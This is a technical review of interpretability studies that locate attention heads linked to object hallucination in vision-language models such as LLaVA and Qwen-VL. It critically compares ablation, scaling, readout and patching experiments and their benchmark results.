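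Yang and colleagues also reran LLaVA's visual instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns from 665,000 examples to answer requests about images. During the run, they compared each head's attention map with its map at the start using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Over 5,000 steps, the maps of the top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than those of the bottom three.

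These measurements of similarity and speed do not establish that the top heads inherited their preference for text from Vicuna. Vicuna never receives an image, so it can pass on only a way of distributing attention within a text, not a preference between image and text. Every head in LLaVA also began as a Vicuna head, including those at the bottom of the ranking. The top heads may have failed to learn to use the image, but the results fit equally well if the bottom heads changed a great deal because they did learn to use it, while most other heads stayed roughly as they were. Neither study reports the similarity for an average head, which would help to separate these explanations.

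The similarity is also partly a consequence of the ratio. If a head gives the image 10% of its attention at one word and 50% at the next, its text weights shrink by different amounts at the two words. Its map then differs from Vicuna's even if it ranks the text tokens in the same order. A head that hardly attends to the image avoids this distortion, so the higher similarity of the top heads may partly reflect the preference for text already found in them.

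A more direct test would measure the text-to-image ratio just before instruction tuning begins, when the language model still has Vicuna's weights but already receives images. The preference for text came from the base model if the top heads had a ratio near 5 at that point, and from tuning if their ratio rose afterward.

### Scaling text down and image up

The ratios and similarities are correlational evidence. The causal evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' scaling test, in which lowering the top heads' attention to text reduced hallucination but raising their attention to the image did not.

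Multiplying the top heads' image attention by 3.5, the largest factor tested, lowers their ratio of text to image attention from 4.75 to 1.36, almost exactly that of the heads at the opposite end of the ranking, which favour grounded words. The model still hallucinated as much as before, which counts against the idea that the balance between text and image matters in itself.

Splitting a head's output by source makes the difference between the two interventions clear:

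$$o^h = s\,o^h_{\text{text}} + r\,o^h_{\text{image}} + o^h_{\text{system}}$$

In the unmodified model, *s* and *r* are both 1. Scaling the text down lowers *s* towards 0, and scaling the image up raises *r* to 3.5. Setting *s* to 0.29 would change the ratio of text to image by the same factor as setting *r* to 3.5, but only lowering *s* removes most of what the head adds from the text. The test suggests that the text part of the output raises the probability of hallucinated words, and that a larger image part does not cancel this effect.

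Yang and colleagues explain the asymmetry with linear algebra. Changing the image weights can only add combinations of the image tokens' vectors. If the text tokens' vectors have components in directions that no such combination can reach, no choice of image weights will cancel them. To test this, they collected the text features in a matrix $S_{\text{text}}$ and the image features in $S_{\text{image}}$, then projected each onto the space spanned by the other:

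$$\big\lVert S_{\text{text}}(S_{\text{text}}^{\top}S_{\text{text}})^{-1}S_{\text{text}}^{\top}S_{\text{image}}\big\rVert_F = 3636.3$$

$$\big\lVert S_{\text{image}}(S_{\text{image}}^{\top}S_{\text{image}})^{-1}S_{\text{image}}^{\top}S_{\text{text}}\big\rVert_F = 15688.5$$

The double bars with the subscript *F* stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The paper calls these numbers projection distances and takes the larger one as evidence that image features cannot represent some directions of the text. But the formulas give the size of the part of the text features that lies in the image space. Testing that claim requires the size of the part left over, $S_{\text{text}}$ minus its projection, relative to the size of $S_{\text{text}}$. If the researchers used the formulas as printed, the two numbers neither support nor refute the explanation.

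A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on the two spaces, is that multiplying the image part by a positive number can cancel a push towards "bench" only if the image part already pushes against "bench". A picture of a dog on a lawn gives a head evidence for "dog" and "grass", but it may contain nothing that lowers the logit of "bench".

Sun and colleagues got a different result when they scaled image attention in their top 20 heads. Hallucination fell as the factor rose to 3.5, the value they chose for their method. Above 12.5 the results got clearly worse, and above 17.5 the model produced only repetitive text. Their method normally also multiplies text attention by 0.1. If they kept that reduction while varying the image factor, the two studies' results are consistent, since more image attention may help once most of the text attention is removed.

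Even then the extra benefit looks small. With text attention multiplied by 0.1 and image attention by 3.5, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIRs of 32.1% and a CHAIRi of 9.9%. In the same study, Yang and colleagues' cut, which does not raise image attention, gave 35.2% and 8.8%. The combination did better on CHAIRs but worse on CHAIRi. The two methods used different lists of heads and different thresholds, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of raising image attention, but it gives no sign that the effect is large.

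### Image attention at real and hallucinated words

The ratios compare one group of heads with another. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared words instead, and found that the model attends less to the image when it names an absent object than when it names a real one. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images, which produced 4,397 real object words and 1,842 hallucinated ones. For each word, they averaged image attention over the 32 heads in each layer and summed the averages for layers 5 to 18. The total was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or an average of about 12% and 9% of the attention per layer.

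The difference had the same direction in LLaVA-1.5-13B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, another open model. It is far too large to be chance, but the two groups of words overlap a good deal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a randomly chosen real word has a higher total than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 74% of the time.

Some of the difference may come from where the words appear in the caption, because the comparison does not match real and hallucinated words by position. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late, when there is more text to attend to, so image attention would be lower for any word at that point.

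Jiang and colleagues then raised image attention in every head across a range of layers. They added a positive amount to the attention scores of the image tokens before the softmax, with larger amounts for regions that many heads attended to. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Layers with raised image attention | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 |
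| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 |

Jiang and colleagues' method works differently from the image scaling that failed in Yang and colleagues' test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. It raises the image scores before the softmax, and because softmax weights sum to one, this also takes attention away from text. For example, adding 1 to every image token's score would raise an image share of 12% to 27% and lower the share of everything else from 88% to 73%. The method makes both changes at once, in all heads of a layer, so its success doesn't show which change helps.

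The result also depends heavily on the strength of the change, and the setting used for the table, 0.5, is close to the point where the captions stop being useful. CHAIRs was 41.6% at 0.4 and 25.0% at 0.5. At 0.6 it was 1.0%, but the captions left out so many real objects that the F1 score fell to 49.3, from 76.7 for the unmodified model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that LLaVA-1.5-7B's words for hallucinated objects attend to the image about as strongly as its words for real ones. They compared the two in captions for 500 COCO images, in layers 20 to 27, where object words attended to the image most. The supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B, each in its own range of layers.

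The two findings concern different layers. Jiang and colleagues number layers from 0 and Wang, Yang and colleagues number them from 1, so layers 20 to 27 in Wang and Yang's study are layers 19 to 26 in Jiang's. Raising attention to the image in those layers hardly changed the hallucination rate. Both results can hold if hallucinated words receive less from the image than words for real objects in the earlier layers but attend to it just as strongly in the later ones. The supplement does describe the curves for real and hallucinated objects as very similar in every layer, but a gap between 12% and 9% would be hard to see on plots that run from 0 to 100%.

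The later study also examined which parts of the image the model attends to. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to a token's vector, to read off the most likely word from the most attended image tokens. When the model correctly named a suitcase, these tokens decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to a phone. A detector built on this check had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%, compared with 65% and 72% for Jiang and colleagues' sum of image attention. The content of the attended region seems to be a better sign of hallucination than the amount of attention it gets.

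The researchers also masked the most attended regions of the image and had the model describe it again. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, about two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, such as a bowl that the model had apparently seen in a round, ceramic-like shape. The rest remained, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, and attention moved to another region. Only this last third seems to come from heads that follow the text. The proportion is uncertain, though, because a new caption may omit the bowl simply because it describes other things. Masking the same number of patches at random would show how often that happens.

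### Whether averaging over heads explains the conflict

Jiang and colleagues' total is an average over all heads, and the formulas in *Same Attention, Different Truths* have one set of attention weights per layer and no index for heads. Such averages can easily miss a change in a few heads. Layers 20 to 27 contain 256 heads. Even if all of Yang and colleagues' top 20 were among them, and each gave the image 20 percentage points less attention at hallucinated words, the average would fall by only 1.6 points. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Equal averages therefore don't show whether the top heads attend less to the image when the model hallucinates.

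Individual heads seem to differ in those layers. Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell real words from hallucinated ones using the image attention of each head separately. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real word and a random hallucinated word in the right order, which is 50% for guessing. The network reached 90% with the heads of layers 5 to 18, compared with 74% for total image attention over the same layers. It still reached 87% with the heads of layers 19 to 26, although the average image attention there is about the same for both kinds of word.

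In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed each head separately from the start, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on both captions and POPE questions. They measured how much of each head's attention went to the system prompt, the image, the user's request and the answer so far. From these shares they derived six features, including image attention and the text-to-image ratio. For each head, they tested whether a higher value of each feature went with hallucinated or faithful words.

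No feature was associated with hallucination in the same direction across heads, models, tasks and layers. Within a single model and task, some heads attended more to the image at hallucinated words and others less. The overall direction for image attention also reversed between captions and POPE.

The reversal is the weakest part of this evidence. For POPE, the researchers fed the model both "Yes" and "No" as answers to every question and counted the wrong one as hallucinated. The model would not have given many of these wrong answers, so its attention in those cases may be a reaction to an error in its input. The disagreement among heads also appears in captions, where the model generated the words itself.

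Averaging across heads discards useful information. For captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a linear detector that received only the layer averages of the four shares had an AUROC of 83%. This rose to 93% with a separate value for each head, and to 92% with each head's image attention alone. Image attention therefore predicts hallucinated words well, provided the detector can count a rise as evidence for hallucination in some heads and against it in others.

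Averaging across heads can explain why *Same Attention, Different Truths* found no difference in layers where single heads differ. But the general claim that hallucination means more attention to text and less to the image also fails when one looks at heads separately. Wang, Jin and colleagues sorted LLaVA's hallucinated caption words by how attention departed from its usual distribution and found three groups: unusually low attention to the image, unusually high attention to the model's own earlier words, and unusually high attention to the image. They did not intervene on the heads, so they could not tell whether these departures cause the hallucination, follow from it, or are a partial correction by the model.

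None of this contradicts the ratio of 4.75, which describes how certain heads distribute their attention, not how that distribution changes when the model hallucinates. A head might favour text equally at every word and still support "bench" more than "dog" because of what it copies from the text. The scaling test fits this possibility, since removing the text part helped while restoring the balance did not. None of the five studies reports the comparison needed to find out, which is the ratio of the top heads at hallucinated and grounded words in similar positions.

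## Scoring heads by what they add to a word's log probability

The rankings so far all come from switching heads off. Qian and colleagues instead ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much each head's output adds to the log probability of a word. The method takes little enough compute to repeat for yes/no questions, multiple choice and captions, and the rankings differed greatly between question formats.

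### From two readouts to a score

The score builds on direct readout, which measures how adding a head's output to the state entering its layer changes a word's log probability. For a set of words $B$, this log probability increase is

$$\Delta^{(l,h)}(B) = \log \sum_{b \in B} P\big(b \mid x^{(l-1)}_t + o^{(l,h)}_t\big) - \log \sum_{b \in B} P\big(b \mid x^{(l-1)}_t\big)$$

In captions, each set contains a single object word, either grounded or hallucinated. In short answers, only the first word of the answer counts. The correct answer forms one set, $B^+$, and all the incorrect alternatives form another, $B^-$. A head's score is its average increase for correct words minus its average increase for incorrect ones:

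$$S^{(l,h)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{(l,h)}(B^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{(l,h)}(B^-)\big]$$

Low scores therefore mark the heads that favour errors. The contrastive influence score has the opposite sign, so hallucination heads score highest on it.

Suppose heads G and H are in the same layer of a model describing the plate of broccoli. The table gives invented probabilities for "broccoli", which is grounded, and "fork", which is hallucinated, each read out at the word's position in the caption.

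| Head | "broccoli" before → after | Log increase | "fork" before → after | Log increase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| H | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.02 → 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Head G raises the probability of both words by one percentage point, so its score would be the same for each on the probability scale. On the log scale, its score is higher for "fork" because that word's probability rises by half, while the probability of "broccoli" rises by only a tenth.

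The log scale comes from *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023), which looked for the MLP neurons behind factual answers in text-only models. In Llama-7B, scoring neurons by how much they increased a word's probability selected only neurons in layers 23 to 31, while scoring them by the increase in log probability selected neurons in layers 17 to 31. A word's probability stays close to zero through most of the network and rises late, so earlier contributions look negligible on that scale. Its log probability rises steadily over roughly the first two thirds of the network.

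They also checked the scores by ablation. Zeroing the ten neurons with the largest log probability increases lowered the correct word's probability from 21.5% to 9.2%, while zeroing neurons chosen by plain probability lowered it to 10.0%. When they zeroed the top ten heads for one kind of knowledge, such as capitals, the probability of correct answers fell by 48% on average for that kind and by 9% for unrelated kinds. So in a text-only model, the readout can find heads that matter for the answer.

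This method is faster than zero-ablating heads one at a time because one pass per caption covers every head. Single-head ablation needs about 1.5 million extra passes for the 1,500 images that Yang and colleagues used. The extra readouts for one word add only about as much arithmetic as running LLaVA-1.5 over 20 more tokens, and the image alone has 576 tokens.

### What the readout leaves out

A head's log probability increase leaves out its effects through later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates a component's direct effect on the logits from its total effect, which includes everything later layers do in response. Ablation measures the total effect. The log probability increase is closer to the direct effect, so when one head works through another, only the later head gets a high score.

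A component's total effect can differ greatly from its direct effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how the text model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and found that the main components' total effects matched their direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly because it influenced later heads that output the correct letter.

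Yu and Ananiadou found the same problem with neurons. They used a separate score to find "query neurons", which activate the neurons that produce the answer. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers of Llama-7B lowered the correct word's probability by 95%, compared with about 1% for random neurons. Most of these query neurons were not among the 1,000 neurons with the largest log probability increases.

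Early layers raise another difficulty because the unembedding is trained only on the final state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that direct readouts systematically favour some words over others until the very end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that frequent words dominate the early predictions even with a trained correction for each layer's readout.

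A short calculation shows how this affects a head's score. Let $v_u$ be the amount that the head's output adds to the logit of word $u$. Apart from the rescaling before the unembedding, the log probability increase for a word $w$ is

$$\Delta(w) = v_w - \log \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, e^{v_u}$$

The first term, the head's push towards the word, doesn't depend on the state $x$. The second is a kind of average of the head's push towards all words, weighted by their current probabilities. If an early readout gives most of the probability to words like "the", the score mainly measures whether the head pushes towards "fork" more than towards "the". Subtracting the increases for hallucinated words from those for grounded ones removes this distortion only if it is equally large for both.

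Some evidence suggests that the readout itself is sound. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared direct readouts with direct effects measured by path patching and found largely similar results that differed mainly in size. However, both measures exclude the influence of later layers, so their agreement is not evidence about heads that work through other heads.

### Rankings for different question formats

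Qian and colleagues scored all heads separately on several datasets and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. They compared the ranking from the adversarial subset of POPE on COCO images with the rankings from POPE's random subset, POPE questions about images from another dataset, GQA, and a multiple-choice version of POPE that they built. The multiple-choice version uses the same kind of images and objects, but asks which of four objects appears in the image, or which does not.

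| Ranking compared with POPE adversarial | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| POPE random, COCO images | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| POPE adversarial, GQA images | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Multiple choice, COCO images | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation with the ranking from captions was −0.01. Both models have 1,024 heads, and two unrelated rankings of that many heads would usually have a correlation between −0.06 and 0.06. The correlation of 0.12 in LLaVA is therefore weak but probably real, while the two low values in Qwen-VL-Chat are within the range expected by chance. Changing the images affected the rankings much less than changing the form of the answer.

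The measure itself creates part of this dependence. The log probability increase is largest for heads that write the answer word, which is "Yes" or "No" in one format and apparently a letter from A to D in the other. An earlier head that detects whether the picture contains a fork could affect the answer in both formats through different later heads, and neither ranking would show it. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that the two formats use different heads to write the answer, but weaker evidence that different heads cause the errors.

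An earlier study, *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024), supports this reading. It used the log probability increase to find the heads that help LLaVA answer questions such as "What is the color of the dog?" The model received either a photograph or a sentence such as "Dog is brown." The answer was a colour in both cases, and the most important heads were similar. They were also similar to those in Vicuna, LLaVA's text-only base model.

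A correlation over all 1,024 heads is also a poor measure of whether two rankings agree on the few heads at the extremes, the ones interventions use. Most heads probably have scores near zero, where small differences can move a head hundreds of places. Two rankings could have a correlation of 0.12 and still share half of their bottom 20. The overlap is easy to check because *AllPath*, the study's code release (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), provides a separate list of heads for each model and benchmark.

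A low score on POPE does not quite mean that a head promotes hallucination, either. The incorrect answer is "Yes" when the object is absent but "No" when it is present, so the score covers missed objects as well. The two answers also compete at the same position. The second term in the formula is then the same for both and cancels, which leaves

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[v_{\text{correct}} - v_{\text{incorrect}}\big]$$

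Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Yes" on every question. It contributes 0.5 to the score when the object is present and −0.5 when the object is absent. With equal numbers of both, as in POPE, its score is zero. A head that biases the model toward "yes" would therefore not appear among the hallucination heads, although it would cause the wrong "yes" answers that POPE was designed to detect.

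Qian and colleagues call the heads ranked by this score "text-to-text" heads, but the calculation uses a head's whole output, including what it takes from the image. Yu and Ananiadou's 2024 method can separate the text and image contributions by adding to the state only the part of the output that came from one position at a time. In their study, 99.8% of the increase came from the colour word when the colour was given in text. The largest increases came from the patches showing the animal when the model saw a photograph. Applying this method to the hallucination heads would show how much of their support for a wrong word comes from text.

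### Blocking the image from the question or the answer

Qian and colleagues also tested how information from the image reaches the answer. The positions that produce the answer can attend to the image tokens directly, or they can attend to the question tokens, which have already attended to the image. The researchers blocked one of these routes at a time in all heads, but they blocked the question's attention to the image only for POPE.

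| Model and blocked attention | POPE random (%) | POPE popular (%) | POPE adversarial (%) | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 85.1 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 52.2 | 14.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, answer to image | 83.2 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 62.4 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, question to image | 52.9 | 47.8 | 48.9 | – | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 84.5 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 43.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, answer to image | 83.4 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 48.0 |
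| Qwen-VL-Chat, question to image | 49.5 | 51.2 | 50.6 | – | – |

Blocking the answer's direct access to the image lowered accuracy on POPE by at most two points, but raised CHAIRs by 10 points in LLaVA and 35 in Qwen-VL-Chat. Blocking the question's access to the image left both models no better than chance on POPE. For yes/no questions, nearly all the useful information from the image therefore reaches the answer through the question.

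Captions also need the direct route, but they don't rely on it alone. With that route blocked, about two thirds of the objects LLaVA named were still in the picture, though some may have been lucky guesses at common objects. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) had earlier blocked each route separately while a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, described 80 COCO images. They scored each new description by how well its objects matched those in the model's original description. With the direct route blocked, the F1 score was 0.4, and the descriptions still covered the most prominent objects. With the request's attention to the image blocked instead, the score was zero, and the model apologised that it could not describe images.

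One detail of the POPE result needs checking, because a model produces its first answer word from the last position of the prompt, so a block that covers only generated tokens would not affect a one-word answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) separately blocked the question, the marker that opens the model's turn, and the generated tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. For direct answers to counting questions, only blocking the question lowered accuracy. Direct answers thus seem to need the image mainly while the model processes the question, even when the block covers the last position.

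The same study shows that format can matter even when the question stays the same. When the model reasoned step by step for up to 120 words before answering, it lost accuracy if the generated tokens could not attend to the image. The loss disappeared when the prompt kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer at once, so the instruction alone was not responsible. It also disappeared when the prompt listed the colours of the objects to be counted. Osaka and colleagues caution that the model may still use a route even if blocking it leaves accuracy unchanged, since other routes may compensate.

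These experiments suggest that the log probability score misses relevant heads on yes/no questions. The score measures a head's contribution only at the position that produces the answer, but the image information that decides the answer enters at the positions of the question. A head that brings evidence about the fork to the word "fork" in the question therefore gets no score for it. In captions, the score measures contributions at a position that does take information directly from the image, so it misses less.

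Different heads also seem to do these two jobs. Qian and colleagues also scored each head by its attention to an object's region when the text first mentioned that object, minus its attention to the whole image when the text mentioned an absent object. They ranked the heads by this score once for objects named in the request and once for objects named in the caption, and the two rankings were largely uncorrelated.

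### Do heads found on one format help on another?

The adaptive cut in text attention that Yang and colleagues developed offers one test, because they used only captions to find the heads it acts on. When Qian and colleagues reran the method, it reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions (CHAIRi fell from 14.6% to 7.5%) but barely changed accuracy on POPE's COCO questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points on POPE questions about images from two other datasets.

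This fits the low correlations between formats. It also fits the blocking experiments. To answer a POPE question, the model has to move information from the question's tokens to the answer position. If the 20 caption heads carried much of that information, blocking their attention to text should have lowered accuracy.

The same cut raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3.1 to 5.7 points, but this is weak evidence that these 20 caption heads in particular matter for that task. Two methods that select no heads raised accuracy by 3.2 to 5.4 points. One compares the model's predictions with those for a distorted image, and the other raises attention to the image across whole layers.

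Sampling may explain why such different methods had similar effects. In the POPE and multiple-choice tests, the model sampled each answer according to the probabilities instead of always giving the most probable one. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.7, the model gives it about 70% of the time. An intervention that raises the probability to 0.9 improves accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even though the correct answer was already the most probable.

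This also complicates the test of the log probability score. For POPE, Qian and colleagues set the output of the 20 lowest-scoring heads to zero. They doubled the output of the 20 highest-scoring heads and of the 10 that ranked highest by attention to the relevant image region. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 2.3 points. When they reduced the output of the lowest-scoring heads by only 20%, accuracy still rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Most of the gain therefore came from strengthening heads that favour correct answers, and removing the supposed hallucination heads probably added about a point at most. They did not test randomly chosen heads for comparison.

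Even that gain may not reflect fewer errors of judgement. The correct answer is usually already the model's most probable one, so a head that weakens whichever answer is most probable will also get a low score. GPT-2 has such heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Removing one would make the model more confident without changing its most probable answer, and accuracy would still rise under sampling. Repeating the tests with the most probable answer each time, instead of a sampled one, would show how much of the gain remains.

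## Patching heads between a misleading question and a neutral one

Misleading questions cause some hallucinations. If a user asks "What color is the ball?" about a photograph without a ball, many models name a colour. A study from May 2026 used activation patching to look for the heads behind such answers in five open models. It used two questions about the same image instead of two images, and copied each head's output from the run on the neutral question into the run on the misleading one.

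As *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out, POPE questions ask the model whether an object is there, while these false-premise questions presuppose the object, so the model has to notice the mistake unprompted. Recent models still often miss it. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), average accuracy on false-premise questions was 72.76% with ordinary absent objects and 43.51% when the absent object looked like something in the picture.

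### Paired questions about one image

The question pairs come from MMMC, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*. They took ordinary questions about photographs and had a language model replace the object in each question with one not among the picture's labels. Human annotators then checked the results. For example, a picture of a hummingbird at some flowers comes with the question "How many fins does the fish have?"

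The May 2026 study measures a model's preference for the hallucinated answer as a difference of log probabilities:

$$D(x) = \log P(y_{\text{hall}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{fact}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image together with a question, $y_{\text{hall}}$ is the answer that accepts the false premise, and $y_{\text{fact}}$ is the one that fits the image. To score a head, the researchers patch its output $o^h$ from the neutral question into the run on the misleading one. The head's importance is the average fall in the preference:

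$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\Big[D(x_{\text{mis}}) - D\big(x_{\text{mis}};\; o^h \leftarrow o^h(x_{\text{neu}})\big)\Big]$$

A head with positive importance is a driving head, and one with negative importance is a resisting head. The table gives invented probabilities for the question about the ball, where "green" is the hallucinated answer and "none" is the factual one.

| Head with its output replaced | "green" | "none" | Preference | Importance |
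|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | – |
| J | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| K | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.20 | −0.81 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Replacing J's output lowers the preference for "green", so J is a driving head. Replacing K's output raises that preference, which means K's normal output under the misleading question reduces it, so K is a resisting head.

Head L has the same importance as J, but replacing its output does not make the factual answer more likely. It only makes the model less sure of "green". Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. In the misleading run, the wrong answer often starts with a high probability, so a patch that only disrupts the model will usually lower that probability more than the factual answer's, which shrinks the difference between them. They recommend checking the two log probabilities separately.

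The direction of the copying also affects which heads score highly. A head's output in the neutral run already reflects what earlier heads computed from the neutral question. A late head can therefore score highly because its output carries their effects, even if the earlier heads score low when patched alone.

### Many driving heads and a few strong resisting ones

The five models were Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used 256 samples to find the heads and held out 500 for testing.

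The total driving effect across all heads was 1.51 times the total resisting effect. It was also spread more evenly across heads. The five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0% of it, while the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the total resisting effect.

Putting both on one scale makes the pattern easier to see. If the resisting effects add up to 100, the driving effects add up to 151. The top five resisting heads then contribute about 27, and the top five driving heads about 21. The strongest resisting heads are thus slightly stronger than the strongest driving heads, and the driving side leads only because of its many weaker heads. (This treats the averages over the five models as if they came from one model, so it is only approximate.)

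The researchers describe this as an imbalance that pushes the model towards the false premise, but some of the imbalance follows from the method. Replacing every head's output at once would bring the model close to its neutral run, where "green" is presumably a much less likely answer than in the misleading run. If the effects of single heads roughly add up, driving effects must outweigh resisting ones whenever the question misleads the model. The ratio of 1.51 is therefore weak evidence about how the model is built. The difference in concentration is more informative because it doesn't follow from the method.

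The rankings are fairly stable. When the researchers split the samples in half and ranked the heads on each half, the two top-30 lists shared on average about 24 driving heads (79.6%) and 19 resisting heads (64.7%). Two random lists of 30 from a thousand heads would share about one. The lower overlap for resisting heads is consistent with their effect being concentrated in a few heads, since the effects of the rest are small and hard to rank.

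An earlier patching experiment suggested that very few heads matter. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) copied activations in LLaVA from runs in which the model rejected an absurd prompt into runs on the same image in which it accepted one. Only a handful of heads consistently corrected the answer. However, the experiment counted a patch as successful only if it changed the model's decision. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such all-or-nothing measures can hide many real contributors, because a head with a small effect rarely changes the decision alone. The many weak driving heads in the later study would barely show up on that measure.

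### Removing each group while the model answers

Patching measures the model's preference before it writes anything. To test whether the heads also affect its written answers, the researchers switched off each group during generation. Switching off the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL, while switching off the resisting heads raised it.

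The opposite effects of the two groups are better evidence than either effect alone. General damage to the model might lower the rate, since a confused answer may not follow the premise, but it probably would not raise the rate for one group and lower it for the other. The drop in LLaVA-NeXT is also far larger than chance would likely produce. The 6.3-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL is a little over twice the standard error for two separate sets of 500 questions, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

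They used zero ablation, although it is cruder, because replacing outputs with their averages made the generated text unstable. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and averaged the results over five draws. They didn't match these heads by layer, so the control has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' random heads, and five draws give little idea of how much random sets vary. Kadir and Sonntag count how many of their layer-matched random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, using 20 draws in most tests and 250 for their two strongest settings. With five draws, the smallest *p*-value this method can give is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the selected heads beat every random set.

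The hallucination rate itself comes from a language model that judges whether an answer follows the false premise. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. People who checked 100 of the judgements on MMMC agreed with 89% of them. A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave similar results when the researchers switched off the driving heads only for questions that a detector had flagged as conflicting with the image:

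| Model | Driving heads switched off | Hallucination rate before → after (%) | Accuracy on other questions before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30 | 25.7 → 22.9 | 75.0 → 75.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 27.5 → 24.0 | 72.4 → 70.2 |
| InternVL3 | 47 | 66.8 → 42.3 | 71.6 → 68.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 50 | 41.7 → 23.0 | 68.1 → 65.1 |
| LLaVA | 64 | 85.1 → 63.5 | 62.1 → 60.6 |

The rate falls in every model, but by only about three points in the two Qwen models. Those models already followed false premises less often, and the researchers switched off fewer of their heads. The accuracy figures are weak evidence of what else the driving heads do, because the detector is meant to leave those heads on for ordinary questions. The three-point loss of accuracy in InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT may mean that the detector often flagged ordinary questions by mistake, or that it rarely did so but switching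 off the heads did much harm when it did.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge on MMMC, but measured a rate of 69.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, compared with 41.7% here. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, different test questions or different instructions for the judge. Comparing rates before and after an intervention within one study avoids this problem.

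### A test with false counts

The counting experiments in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) have a stronger control. The researchers asked each of three models to count the objects in pictures, such as one of three waterlilies. They kept only the pictures that the model counted correctly, then told it to "describe the four waterlilies in the image". If the model described four, the error came from the prompt, because the model had already counted them correctly.

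They mean-ablated the heads one at a time, ranked them by how often ablation switched the model from the false count to the true one, and then ablated the top heads together. As a control, they ablated an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads ablated | False count repeated, before (%) | Random heads ablated (%) | Selected heads ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 |
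| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 |

The models mostly gave the true count instead. In Qwen2-VL, for example, the share of correct counts rose from 37.7% to 70.7%. So the ablation made the answers more accurate rather than just vaguer, and the layer-matched control shows that the effect depends on which heads in those layers are ablated.

Three heads in Qwen2-VL had a much larger effect than 30 driving heads in Qwen2.5-VL, possibly because the tasks differed. To repeat a false count, a model only has to copy a number from the prompt, and a few copying heads may be enough for that. The question about the ball contains no colour to copy, so the model has to treat the ball as present and get "green" from somewhere else, which could involve many more heads.

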